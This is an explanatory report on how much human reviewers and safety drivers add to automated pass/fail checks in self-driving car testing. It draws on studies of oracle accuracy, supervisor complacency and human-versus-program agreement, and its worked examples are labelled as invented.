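# Human oversight in the testing of self-driving cars: how much it improves the detection of failures

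## What a human checker does in testing a self-driving car

A self-driving car runs on software that detects what is on the road, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Developers test this software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads before they let a car drive with nobody at the wheel. Programs do most of the judging in simulation because there is too much simulated driving for people to watch. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) puts Waymo's total at more than 15 billion miles. Some human checkers watch recordings of finished test drives, some look for situations in which the software will fail, and some sit in the driver's seat of a test car, ready to take over. This report examines how many failures they catch that the programs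 miss, and how many they miss themselves.

People catch some failures that automated checks miss, but how many depends on the task, and no single percentage covers every case. No team appears to have published a trial in which it ran one complete simulation campaign twice, with human review and without. The existing measurements each cover only one kind of human work under one set of conditions.

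### From simulation to the open road

Waymo (2020) published an unusually full account of a testing programme. Its details are out of date, but the order of the stages has not changed much. The first stage is simulation, in which engineers run the driving software in a traffic scenario that they have written from scratch or taken from a road or track recording. A program then measures what the simulated car did. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests covered thousands of scenarios that call for immediate braking or steering. In these tests, the program compared the software with a simulated reference driver, whose reaction time and braking the company had modelled on data from human drivers. People choose the scenarios and set the standard for passing. In some programmes they also watch recordings of the simulated runs afterwards and can overrule the program.

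On a test track, engineers expose a physical car to staged hazards and can cause faults on purpose, for example by disabling part of the braking system. Instruments record whether the car stopped in time. People decide whether the results are good enough for public roads. Under the *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026, a manufacturer must first test under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads and weather as closely as practicable. It must also have "reasonably determined" that driving there is safe.

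The next stage puts the car in traffic with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the automation and takes over when needed. A switch to manual control is called a disengagement. After a disengagement, testers cannot observe what the software would have done next, so Waymo used counterfactual simulation, rerunning the recorded event to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a safety driver and only 74,000 of them driverless.

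In driverless testing, nobody in the car supervises it, so the software has to detect its own faults and bring the car to a safe stop. If the software can't determine how to proceed, a remote assistant may give it guidance but doesn't drive the car. Staff study incidents afterward. The main human decision comes earlier, when somebody approves removing the safety driver. At Waymo in 2020, that approval followed a review of all the test results, and the company described the last step as a matter of safety and engineering judgement.

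Regulators have since written this order into law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the sequence as testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, then commercial service, with 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles. Before commercial service, the department must also be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The United Nations forum for vehicle rules took a similar approach in the regulation for driverless systems that it adopted in June 2026. According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on monitoring and on the safety case, the manufacturer's structured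 argument that its system is safe enough, which a person must read and find convincing.

### Three jobs that need separate evidence

A human reviewer judges a simulated or recorded run after it ends. In *ViSTA*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, for a 2021 testing competition. Scripts first checked whether the car had collided, come too close to something or broken the speed limit. At least three experts then considered those results and the car's behaviour, settled any differences by consensus or vote, and issued a final and binding verdict. They could fail a run outright or record a "non-conformity", a pass with reservations.

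A person searching for failures decides what to test, such as which junction to use, which pedestrian to include and how late the other car brakes. That person may never judge a run, since a program can do that. Piazzoni and colleagues wrote many of their scenarios by hand to get variety and used automation mostly to produce slight variations on them. A good searcher exposes more failures in the same number of simulated runs.

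A safety driver has to notice that something is going wrong, decide that the car will not correct the problem, and act, all before the outcome is known. A reviewer, by contrast, can pause the recording, watch a pedestrian again and look up the exact clearance. A reviewer may also get a batch of short clips with plenty of failures in it, while a safety driver may sit through hours in which the car does nothing wrong. Psychologists expect those conditions to produce vigilance decrement (falling detection of rare signals over time) and automation complacency (less checking of a system that usually works).

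A study in which reviewers spot nine out of ten dangerous clips is very weak evidence of how well a safety driver will detect failures in the third hour of a shift. The consequences of error also differ. A reviewer who wrongly flags a run wastes an engineer's afternoon, and one who misses a failure leaves a defect in the software to be found later. A safety driver who takes over needlessly does almost no harm, but missing a failure can lead to a death, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Reviewers and safety drivers will therefore probably set different thresholds for acting, even if their eyesight and judgement are identical.

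In a review study, the share of failures that people caught can be calculated, because every run in the batch can have a reference verdict. A search experiment gives only a count of failures found, with no way of knowing how many there were to find. Road records include the takeovers and crashes, but mostly leave out the moments when the safety driver should have taken over but didn't, and no crash followed.

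### How an automated check works

An automated check is a program that decides whether a test run passed or failed. Software engineers call it a test oracle. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) explains that the "oracle problem" occurs when no such mechanism exists or using one is not feasible. In driving tests, the check usually computes a number from the simulator's log of every object's position, speed and heading at each time step, and the run fails if that number crosses a threshold.

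A test can measure lane departure by the smallest distance between the centre of the car and the edge of the area where it may drive. When that distance reaches zero, the car is out of its lane. Researchers call one common version the out-of-bound metric, and it was still widely used as a pass/fail test in March 2026, according to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

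The minimum-distance check takes the gap $d_i(t)$ between the car and each object $i$ at each time $t$, and fails the run if

$$\min_{i,t} d_i(t) \le \theta$$

where the tester chooses $\theta$. A collision check is the same thing with $\theta = 0$. Even this has a catch. As Zhong and colleagues describe, many tools take the distance between the centres of two vehicles and subtract half the length of each. That works for cars in a line. Put two cars 4.5 metres long side by side with their centres 3 metres apart, and the formula gives a gap of minus 1.5 metres, a collision, although there is more than a metre of air between the doors. A related check, time to collision, estimates how long the car has before it hits something if both keep their present speed and path.

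Each of these rules covers one way of driving badly, and a car can drive badly in other ways. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of runs that passed a lane-departure check because the car stayed in its lane. In one, the car went through a red light. In the other, it ignored a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed towards solid roadside posts.

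Many tools have a rule that accounts for red lights, but other situations are harder to write rules for. In tests by Piazzoni and colleagues, Apollo stopped safely behind a bus and then never tried to overtake it, which is correct at a bus stop, but only for a while. In another run, the car drove slowly behind a pedestrian who was walking in the road, waited until the pedestrian stopped, and then passed dangerously close even though an empty lane was available. The reviewers' criteria include braking "without a valid reason". A program can easily measure deceleration, but it needs a description of every good reason to brake before it can identify a bad one.

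Questions of blame also make it hard to decide whether the driving software has failed, for example when another vehicle rams the test car from behind. Piazzoni and colleagues failed Apollo in roughly that situation because it took no evasive action, though they attributed the unsafe behaviour to the other vehicle. Other teams count only collisions for which the test car bears some responsibility, and Zhong and colleagues list the proxies they use for it, such as whether the object was in front of the car or within range of its sensors. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that an automated check also relies on human judgement, exercised in advance by whoever wrote the rule and picked the threshold.

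### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a team simulates 1,000 runs, of which 50 are real failures. The numbers are invented.

| | Real failure | No real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags the run | 40 (caught) | 20 (false alarms) |
| Check passes the run | 10 (missed) | 930 (correct passes) |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the check catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A false alarm is a flagged run that was not a failure. The 20 false alarms here are about 2% of the runs without a failure but a third of all flagged runs, so it matters which figure a study reports.

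A human reviewer then watches the 940 runs that the check passed and finds 4 of the 10 missed failures. Added detection is the share of all real failures that the reviewer caught and the check missed. Here it is 4 out of 50, or 8%, which raises the combined detection rate to 88%. The same 4 failures are 40% of those the check missed.

A reviewer who sees only the runs flagged by automated checks can weed out false alarms but cannot detect failures the checks missed. The manual audit in *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has this limit. The study started from 1,000 simulated runs of the open-source driving system Autoware, with automated checks for collisions, red-light violations, lane departures and getting stuck. The checks flagged 169 runs. The audit of those runs found 13 whose failure labels differed from the program's records and another 19 that remained uncertain. This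 is useful evidence about the quality of the flags, but it does not show how many failures were among the other 831 runs.

### What "real failure" can mean

The table can be filled in only if somebody knows which runs belong in which column. The simulator can record whether two simulated objects touched, but it has no such record of whether an overtaking manoeuvre was rude or reckless. Even a clear simulated crash might not happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, reports that a simulator hides failures when its conditions are easier than real ones, and that an inaccurate simulator can produce failures that do not occur in a physical car.

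Researchers therefore use substitutes for the truth, such as agreement between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in all three simulators used. This removes many false failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it would keep those caused by a flaw common to all three and discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

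Another substitute is to trust the more detailed simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a detailed one and found that their pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for a second driving system, FrenetiX. Most of the matches were passes. The two simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simple one often missed failures that appeared in the detailed one. The detection rate measured for the same check or reviewer could therefore change a good deal depending on which simulator is the reference.

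The third option is to ask people, who do not always agree either. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a collection of driving scenes with unusual obstacles, three annotators marked which combinations of speed and steering would be acceptable in each scene. They gave identical answers for 78.51% of 1,768 samples. Because one extra acceptable action counted as disagreement, this figure probably understates how closely they agreed. Still, some disagreements were about choices that matter in a crash, such as whether to stay in the lane or steer around the obstacle. If a panel's verdict defines what a real failure is, the panel by definition cannot miss one, and any disagreement between the panel and the program counts as the program's error, even when the program was right.

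On public roads, testers usually rely on counterfactual simulation, rerunning a takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. They count the takeover as a "real failure" if the rerun ends in a collision, so any error in the simulator carries over into the count. If the safety driver did not take over and the car hit nothing, there is often no rerun, and there may be no record that anything went wrong.

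## How much a human checker can add, in theory

Suppose a team knows every real failure in a batch of simulated runs. Let $m$ be the share of those failures that the automated check catches. Let $h$ be the share of the remaining failures, the ones the check missed, that a human reviewer catches. If a run counts as failed when either of them flags it, the combined detection rate is

$$D = m + (1 - m)\,h$$

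The second term is the added detection. For the invented table of 1,000 runs above, $D = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.88$.

If a check already catches a fraction $m$ of failures, even a perfect reviewer can add at most $1 - m$. A reviewer can add at most 5 percentage points to a check that catches 95% of failures, but the same reviewer might add 30 to a poor one. A figure for added detection therefore applies only to a particular reviewer working with a particular check.

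### When people and programs miss the same failures

A reviewer's overall catch rate can stand in for $h$ only if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the check's. Suppose the check catches 70% of failures and the reviewer, shown all of them, catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, the combined rate is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$. But if the reviewer's 20 misses in every 100 failures all fall among the 30 that the check also missed, the reviewer adds only 10, and the combined rate is 80%. If the reviewer catches all 30, it is 100%. The two overall rates are compatible with any combined rate from 80% to 100%.

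Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through this problem for breast-cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient. Some cancers are harder to see than others. Write $a(x)$ for the program's chance of missing case $x$ and $b(x)$ for the reader's. If the two examine the case separately, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen cancer is

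$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a, b)$$

where the bars mean averages over all cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the program tend to be hard for the reader too, and the pair then does worse than the two averages suggest. When it is negative, they do better.

The same authors give a numerical example, using illustrative figures that they describe as realistic in size. Nine in ten cancers are easy and one in ten is difficult. The program misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the program has missed a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. When the program has marked the cancer, the reader misses it in 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. The reader catches 81% of all cancers but only 54% of those the program missed, partly because more of them are difficult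 and partly because the reader gets no prompt.

In driving tests, how much a human reviewer's misses overlap with an automated check's depends on why the check missed the failure. A reviewer adds a lot to a lane-departure check, because most of the red-light violations it misses are obvious at a glance. But if the simulated road has more grip than the real one, the car stops in time in the simulation, and both the check and the reviewer pass the run, however carefully the reviewer watches.

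A reviewer's performance also depends on what they know about the check's verdict. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, noted that an operator may fail to react to danger because the computer raised no alarm, though they doubted that "over-reliance" was the right name for this. A team that wants $h$ for its own process should therefore measure it on failures the check missed, with reviewers who see the same verdicts and displays as they would at work. Counting how often people and programs disagree is not enough, because it doesn't show who was right.

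### Where to spend a reviewer's time

In another invented example, a team simulates 10,000 runs, of which 100 are real failures. The automated check catches 70 of them and raises 200 false alarms, so it flags 270 runs and passes 9,730, including the 30 other failures. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are real failures, is 70 out of 270, or 26%.

The plan that takes the least reviewer time is to have a reviewer watch only the 270 flagged runs. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the real failures and rejects 80% of the false alarms, 63 real failures and 40 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 26% to 61%, but detection falls from 70% to 63%, because the reviewer rejects 7 real failures and never sees the 30 that weren't flagged. The formula for $D$ doesn't apply here, since it assumes that nobody can overrule a flag.

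Giving the reviewer the final decision also limits how much a better check can help. If the check caught all 100 failures, this reviewer would still confirm only 90. The same limit appears in the screening example of Strigini and colleagues. Cutting the program's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowered the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because the reader did almost as well on those cases without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are far less common, lowered it to 17.1%. A driving team could avoid most of the loss by letting reviewers move doubtful flags to the bottom of the queue instead of deleting them.

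To find missed failures, somebody has to watch runs that the check passed. Watching all 9,730 would take about 160 hours at a minute each. A random sample of 500 would contain about 1.5 of the 30 missed failures on average, with roughly a one-in-five chance of containing none. A reviewer who spots 80% of the failures they watch would find 1.2 on average, which would raise detection from 70% to 71%.

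A random sample can at least give an unbiased estimate of how many failures the check is missing, but 500 runs is a small sample for this purpose. Even if the check had missed 56 failures, nearly twice the true number, the sample would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Now suppose the team can rank the passed runs by how suspicious they look, and half of the missed failures end up in the top 500. The reviewer sees 15 of these failures and spots 12, which raises detection to 82%. In the formula, $h$ is the share of misses that reach the reviewer times the share of those that the reviewer recognises, here $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, compared with about 0.04 for the random sample. The whole difference comes from the ranking, because the reviewer is equally skilled and spends the same time in both cases.

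| Review plan (invented numbers) | Runs watched | Real failures caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check alone | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Review of flagged runs only | 270 | 63 | 63% |
| Check plus 500 random passed runs | 500 | 71.2 on average | 71% |
| Check plus 500 top-ranked passed runs | 500 | 82 | 82% |
| Flagged runs and 500 top-ranked passed runs | 770 | 75 | 75% |

The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that a ranking can gather half the misses, which may be hard to meet. A ranking based on the check's own measurement will probably have the same blind spots. If the check fails any run with a gap under half a metre, and the ranking lists the other runs by their smallest gap, the reviewer will see near misses first. A car that drove through an empty junction on a red light will stay near the bottom. The ranking needs some other sign of trouble, such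 as odd braking or disagreement between two simulators.

### Koopman and Osyk's argument about safety drivers

A safety driver is supposed to watch every mile, so nobody has to choose what to show them. The difficulty is staying attentive enough to catch a failure when it comes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as one combined system. Let $f$ be the number of software failures per mile that need a human response, and $u$ the probability that the safety driver doesn't handle one, either by reacting too late or by doing the wrong thing. The rate of unhandled failures is then

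$$R = f \times u$$

Halving the software's failure rate would halve the risk from this source if $u$ stayed the same, but Koopman and Osyk argue that it doesn't. They expect the supervisor's job to get harder as the software improves, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely needs them. Laboratory experiments on attention give this some support. Supervisability, the likelihood that a supervisor will catch and correct a system's failures, therefore depends on how often and in what way the system fails.

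An invented example shows how a less attentive safety driver could cancel out an improvement in the software. A car that fails every 10 miles keeps its driver busy, and the driver misses only 1 failure in 10,000, which leaves one unhandled failure per 100,000 miles. After a year of development, the software fails only once every 10,000 miles, a thousand times less often, but the driver now misses 1 failure in 5. That leaves one unhandled failure per 50,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

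Koopman and Osyk expect the danger to peak in the middle of development. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds shouldn't be on a public road. One that fails every few minutes is tiring to supervise, but the driver has good reason to stay alert. The most dangerous stage comes when failures are too rare to hold the driver's attention but still too common to ignore. After that, the software may be so reliable, or so good at warning of its own failures, that even a fairly disengaged driver is enough. This suggests that a company should tighten supervision as its software moves from immature to moderately good, even though the natural temptation is to relax it.

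The combined-detection formula can include warnings. Suppose the car detects 90% of its own failures and alerts the driver, who handles all of them, and the driver notices half of the remaining, silent failures. The combined detection rate is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and $u$ is 5%. Here too the driver's rate has to come from silent failures, so a test in which an alarm goes off before every takeover can't provide it.

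### How steep the curve has to be

It is not enough for $u$ to rise as $f$ falls. For total risk to go up, $u$ has to rise proportionally faster than $f$ falls. In terms of the slope of the curve, the condition is

$$-\frac{f}{u}\,\frac{du}{df} > 1$$

Halving the software's failure rate makes the combined system less safe only if it also more than doubles the chance that the human checker misses a failure. If it raises that chance by half, the combined system still gets safer, but by less than the software alone does.

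The table compares two invented crews. Both get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, but the attentive crew never worsens fast enough to undo the gains from better software. With the lapsing crew, the car is four times as dangerous at 1,000 miles between failures as at 10, and it becomes safer again only when the software is very good.

| Miles between software failures | Attentive crew misses | Miles per unhandled failure | Lapsing crew misses | Miles per unhandled failure |
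|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 25 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 5,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 | 20,000,000 | all | 1,000,000 |

Total risk must eventually fall again as the car improves, because a driver can't miss more than every failure. For the same reason, if the failure rate drops a thousandfold, total risk can rise only if the driver was initially missing fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. If the driver in the earlier example had started by missing 1 in 100, the original car would have had an unhandled failure every 1,000 miles. The improved car would have had one every 10,000 miles even if the driver missed every failure. The dramatic version of the argument therefore requires safety drivers who are extremely good at the start,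 and missing only 1 failure in 10,000 would be very hard for anyone.

The practical advice holds even if testing has no dangerous middle stage. Koopman and Osyk are also concerned with whether the test car is as safe as an ordinary car with a human driver, and it can fall short of that standard while its own record is improving. A company that measures its drivers' miss rate on an early version and assumes the same rate a year later will underestimate the risk if $u$ has risen at all. The argument lacks a measured curve. Koopman's illustrative curves are hypothetical, so they show that a dangerous middle stage is possible, but not whether real test programmes pass through one.

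### What later models add

Besides boredom, $u$ can rise because the failures that remain after developers fix the easy ones may be harder for anybody to catch in time. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) isolated this effect by using a supervisor that can't get bored. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulator, saved it at five stages of training and paired each version with the same emergency-braking program, which tracked obstacles with its own laser sensor. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the braking program. The researchers then replayed the runs and let the program brake in the last two seconds before each crash.

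In the lightest traffic, crashes without the braking program fell from 0.50 per kilometre for the second version to 0.29 for the fifth. The share of those crashes that the program prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the braking program, but 18% more often with it. Anyone who assumed that the program would work as well with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels.

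This is a real but limited instance of the reversal. These cars crashed every few kilometres, and in the simulation the braking program could prevent crashes but never cause them. The result also depends on which versions are compared, since the fifth was safer than the first at every traffic level with the program active. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and don't claim to show how common it is. A human supervisor might suffer from both effects at once, or might handle unusual failures that develop slowly better than a simple braking program would.

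A single curve for $u$ may also be too simple. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a later essay about cars whose owners supervise them, describes a hypothetical car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and then drives through the next one. The driver has long since stopped worrying about stop signs, even if the same car is bad at motorway exits and the driver watches it closely there. On this view, complacency attaches to each capability separately, and the total becomes a sum over types of failure:

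$$R = \sum_i f_i\,u_i$$

A driver kept busy by a car's many small, familiar faults could still be unprepared for the rare one that kills somebody. An overall failure rate would hide this risk. For the same reason, a company can't make supervision safe simply by leaving a few harmless faults in the software to keep drivers alert.

There is reason to think that the curve flattens at some point. Strigini and colleagues warned in 2003 that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as the screening program improved. But they added that the program's misses were already so rare that readers might never notice a further improvement, and so might not change their behaviour. The same could be true of a safety driver who sees one serious failure a year. If the software improves to one every three years, the driver can hardly tell, so little of the improvement would be lost to reduced attention.

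Models of remote supervision treat the supervisor's time as the scarce resource and leave out attention. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) and its successor, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), study how many people a fleet needs to supervise cars as they merge into traffic. In the earlier model, preventing the need for supervision helped more than adding supervisors. The later paper found that pooling supervisors across a wider area helps, especially when the reliability target is high, and left human-factors questions to future work. Both models treat fewer calls for help as purely a benefit. That may be a fair approximation when an event triggers a call to the supervisor, but it doesn't cover a person in the driver's seat who has to notice a failure without an alert.

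*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post that also defends road testing, accepts that safety drivers are imperfect and that the tests put the public at some risk. It asks how much risk is tolerable, given that society lets teenagers learn to drive on public roads under adult supervision. The comparison is reasonable for an immature car, but less reassuring for one that hasn't made a mistake for two months. A learner makes many mistakes, so the supervising adult expects them, which puts the pair at the safe end of Koopman and Osyk's curve.

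### What data would fix the curve

Companies that test on public roads count disengagements, but a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that the software is improving. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider extrapolating that trend useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A takeover shows that the driver acted, so in terms of the formula, the count falls when the software fails less often and also when drivers miss more of the failures. To separate the two, a team needs a count of the missed failures, which road records mostly leave out.

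Even with perfect records, data on failures accumulates slowly. If a car averages 30 miles an hour and fails once every 10,000 miles, its safety driver will face one failure in about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. Observing 100 failures would take a million miles, or about 17 years of full-time driving by one person. If the drivers missed 20 of those failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. A large fleet can drive a million miles, but its software will have changed several times by then.

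Planting faults on a closed track or in a driving simulator is faster, and the researchers know exactly how many failures there were. They could vary how often one type of failure occurs, which would isolate the effect of frequency on attention, then vary the type while keeping the frequency fixed. But planted faults also teach the driver to expect faults. Screening trials have the same problem. Strigini and colleagues point out that these trials include a far higher proportion of cancers than the less than 1% found among the women screened, because they would otherwise take too long, and that this may change how readers perform. A driver's performance during an afternoon in a simulator with six failures is therefore a poor guide to performance in the seventh week of an uneventful road test.

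A third possibility is to measure attention directly during the long stretches when nothing fails. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) starts from Koopman and Osyk's product and proposes a system that combines data from the driver and the vehicle to detect inattention and give warnings. Such a system might lower $u$, and its records could show whether attention drops as the software improves. Turning those records into a miss rate would be harder, because a driver can look straight at a red light and still assume that the car is about to brake. Wang and Pinto's review of models of aircraft pilots, in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), also notes that vigilance and boredom are difficult to define precisely or measure directly, although engineers have found them useful in models.

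## Studies that compare human verdicts with automated pass/fail checks

We found no published trial in which a team ran the same simulation campaign with and without human review, so the share of an automated check's missed failures that a reviewer catches has to be estimated from less direct evidence. The closest work is a proposal by Chia, Kang and Timperley (2025), *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing*, to build an automated check with and without human feedback and compare the accuracy of the two versions. The paper reports no results, and its worked example is a delivery drone.

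Researchers have asked people to judge driving that a program has also checked, to see how well the verdicts match. The automated checks in these studies range from a single lane-departure rule to an AI model trained on thousands of human labels.

### Lane departure and the feeling of safety

Birchler and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with the two wrongly passed tests described earlier, at a red light and over a speed bump. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a lane-departure check passes dangerous driving.

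In the experiment, 50 volunteers, 37 of them from computer science, watched drives simulated in BeamNG.tech and CARLA and rated each one from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). For each simulator, they watched first on an ordinary screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. They rated one drive on a clear road and one with obstacles from each viewpoint.

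Drives that passed the lane-departure check generally got higher ratings. If one rating of a passing drive and one of a failing drive are drawn at random, the passing drive's rating is higher about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. A check unrelated to people's sense of safety would score 50%, so the link is real but weak. The paper also reports a very small probability that the difference is due to chance. That calculation treats the ratings as independent, although each volunteer gave many of them, so the 66% is more useful.

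On failing drives, obstacles lowered the ratings considerably, and volunteers judged the clear road safer in 71% of comparisons. On passing drives, they did so in only 56%, which could be due to chance. A lane-departure check gives the same result whether the car drifts onto empty grass or into a parked vehicle, while people also consider what the car might hit. One volunteer declined to call a drive across the grass "very unsafe" because nothing there posed a threat. Judgements like this could help a team decide which defect to fix first, though a collision check would provide much of the same information.

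The headset made no statistically clear difference (p = 0.16), which is mildly reassuring for teams whose reviewers work at a desk. Control over the car did make a difference. In the last CARLA drives, the volunteers could set the speed with a keyboard while the software steered, and they rated these drives as safer than similar ones without control in about 60% of comparisons (p = 0.013). Birchler and colleagues suggest that people may distrust the software and feel better when they can intervene. But the volunteers may also have made the drives safer by slowing down, and they had already had practice by then. The paper also reports that obstacles made people more uneasy when they had control, but the effect sizes it gives for the two conditions are almost identical (0.63 and 0.64). If control does make driving feel safer, a safety driver may be more lenient than a reviewer who watches a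 recording of the same drive.

These results all concern perceived safety. Nobody independently established which drives would have hurt someone, so the study can't give a detection rate for the volunteers or for the automated check.

Lane departure is also a weak check to compare with human reviewers. *scenoRITA* (2021), a paper on a program that generates test scenarios, says that earlier work mostly relied on a single check, either for collisions or for lane keeping. Its own tests checked for collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking. A second or third automated check would therefore catch some of the failures that a reviewer finds and a single check misses, with almost no extra effort.

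### Traffic rules compared with fifteen drivers

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling in the table of hits and misses. Its system uses metamorphic testing, which compares the driving software's responses to two versions of the same scene, so nobody has to specify the correct speed in advance. For example, it might add a red light to a recorded clip of a car approaching a junction and require the software to choose a lower speed than it did for the original clip.

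Language models extracted these requirements from the traffic rules of Germany and California, and image and video generators edited the clips. Six driving models then predicted a speed and steering angle for each clip. To pass when the requirement was to slow down, the predicted speed had to fall by more than a margin based on the spread of the models' predictions. The models did not drive a car, even in simulation.

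The researchers recruited 15 licensed drivers online and showed them 118 pairs of original and edited clips. For each pair, the drivers said whether the predicted motion was reasonable, given the change to the scene.

| Share of all cases | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Check reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Check reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

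The drivers objected in 48.3% of cases, and the check flagged about 61% of those (29.3% of all cases). The drivers agreed with about two-thirds of the violations the check reported. They also objected to about a third of the cases it passed, so a person reviewing passed runs would find many problems. The share of passed runs with problems would be far lower in an ordinary test campaign, where most runs go well.

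The paper reports a false positive rate of 14.8% and a false negative rate of 19.0%, but these are shares of all cases. If the drivers' verdicts are correct, the automated check raised a false alarm in 29% of the acceptable cases and missed 39% of the violations. Human review would then catch that missed 39%, assuming the drivers missed nothing.

The check and the drivers gave the same verdict in 66.2% of cases. This sounds better than it is, because two judges who objected at random to 44.1% and 48.3% of cases would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here it works out as

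$$\kappa = \frac{0.662 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.32$$

### When the raters disagree with each other

The drivers agreed with the program about as well as they agreed with one another. On similar measures, agreement was 0.32 with the program and 0.25 among the drivers. Both figures are low, and the small difference between them means little because one comes from five-point ratings and the other from yes-or-no verdicts.

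The four percentages in the table don't correspond to whole numbers out of 118, so they probably count individual ratings rather than one agreed verdict per clip. In that case, some of the 19.0% comes from single drivers objecting to things that most of the others would have accepted. If each driver applies the same underlying standard with independent errors, drivers who agree with each other at 0.25 would agree with the standard at about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Even a flawless check would then score only about 0.5 against a single driver. The check's 0.32 looks less poor compared with that maximum, and a majority verdict for each clip would have been a fairer test of it.

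Liang and colleagues describe two of the disagreements in detail. In one, the system added a red light and the car slowed down, so the check passed it. The drivers expected the car to stop, as the traffic rule requires. But the system checked only for slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before, not for stopping. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the driving models, which they say rarely predict a speed of zero because of biases in their training data. That may be true, but the check would still have passed a car that only slowed for the light. The human objection is very useful here because correcting the check would fix the verdict in every red-light test.

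In the other case, the system added snow and the car kept its speed. The check reported a violation, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. Liang and colleagues agree with the check because they hold that drivers should slow down in snow. Whether the car should have slowed down depends on how fast it was already going and how slippery the road was, which is hard to judge from an edited video. The table lists this case as a false alarm by the program, which assumes that the drivers were right.

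The clips may have added to the confusion. The original recordings were only about a second long, and the same drivers rated the realism of the edited versions at an average of 3.61 out of 5. Some complained of blur or of trees that had disappeared.

### Rules written by people and rules extracted by machine

Writing the rules also takes human judgement, and Liang and colleagues tested whether a machine could do it. They compared machine-extracted rules with nine that researchers had written by hand for earlier studies. The extracted rules triggered more violations on all six driving models in both regions. The gap ranged from about 1 percentage point (17.0% of cases against 15.9%) to 14 points (25.7% against 11.4%). One likely reason is that the extracted rules produced 46 kinds of change to a scene, including a dust storm and a crash on the road ahead, while the hand-written ones produced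 nine.

It is unclear whether the extracted rules found more real failures than the hand-written ones. The 15 drivers judged only cases from the extracted rules, so the false alarm rate of the hand-written rules is unknown. If two-thirds of the violations from the extracted rules were real, as the drivers' answers suggest, and all of those from the hand-written rules were, the hand-written rules would have found more real violations in nine of the twelve comparisons. Assuming that the hand-written rules raised no false alarms is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on their false alarm rate.

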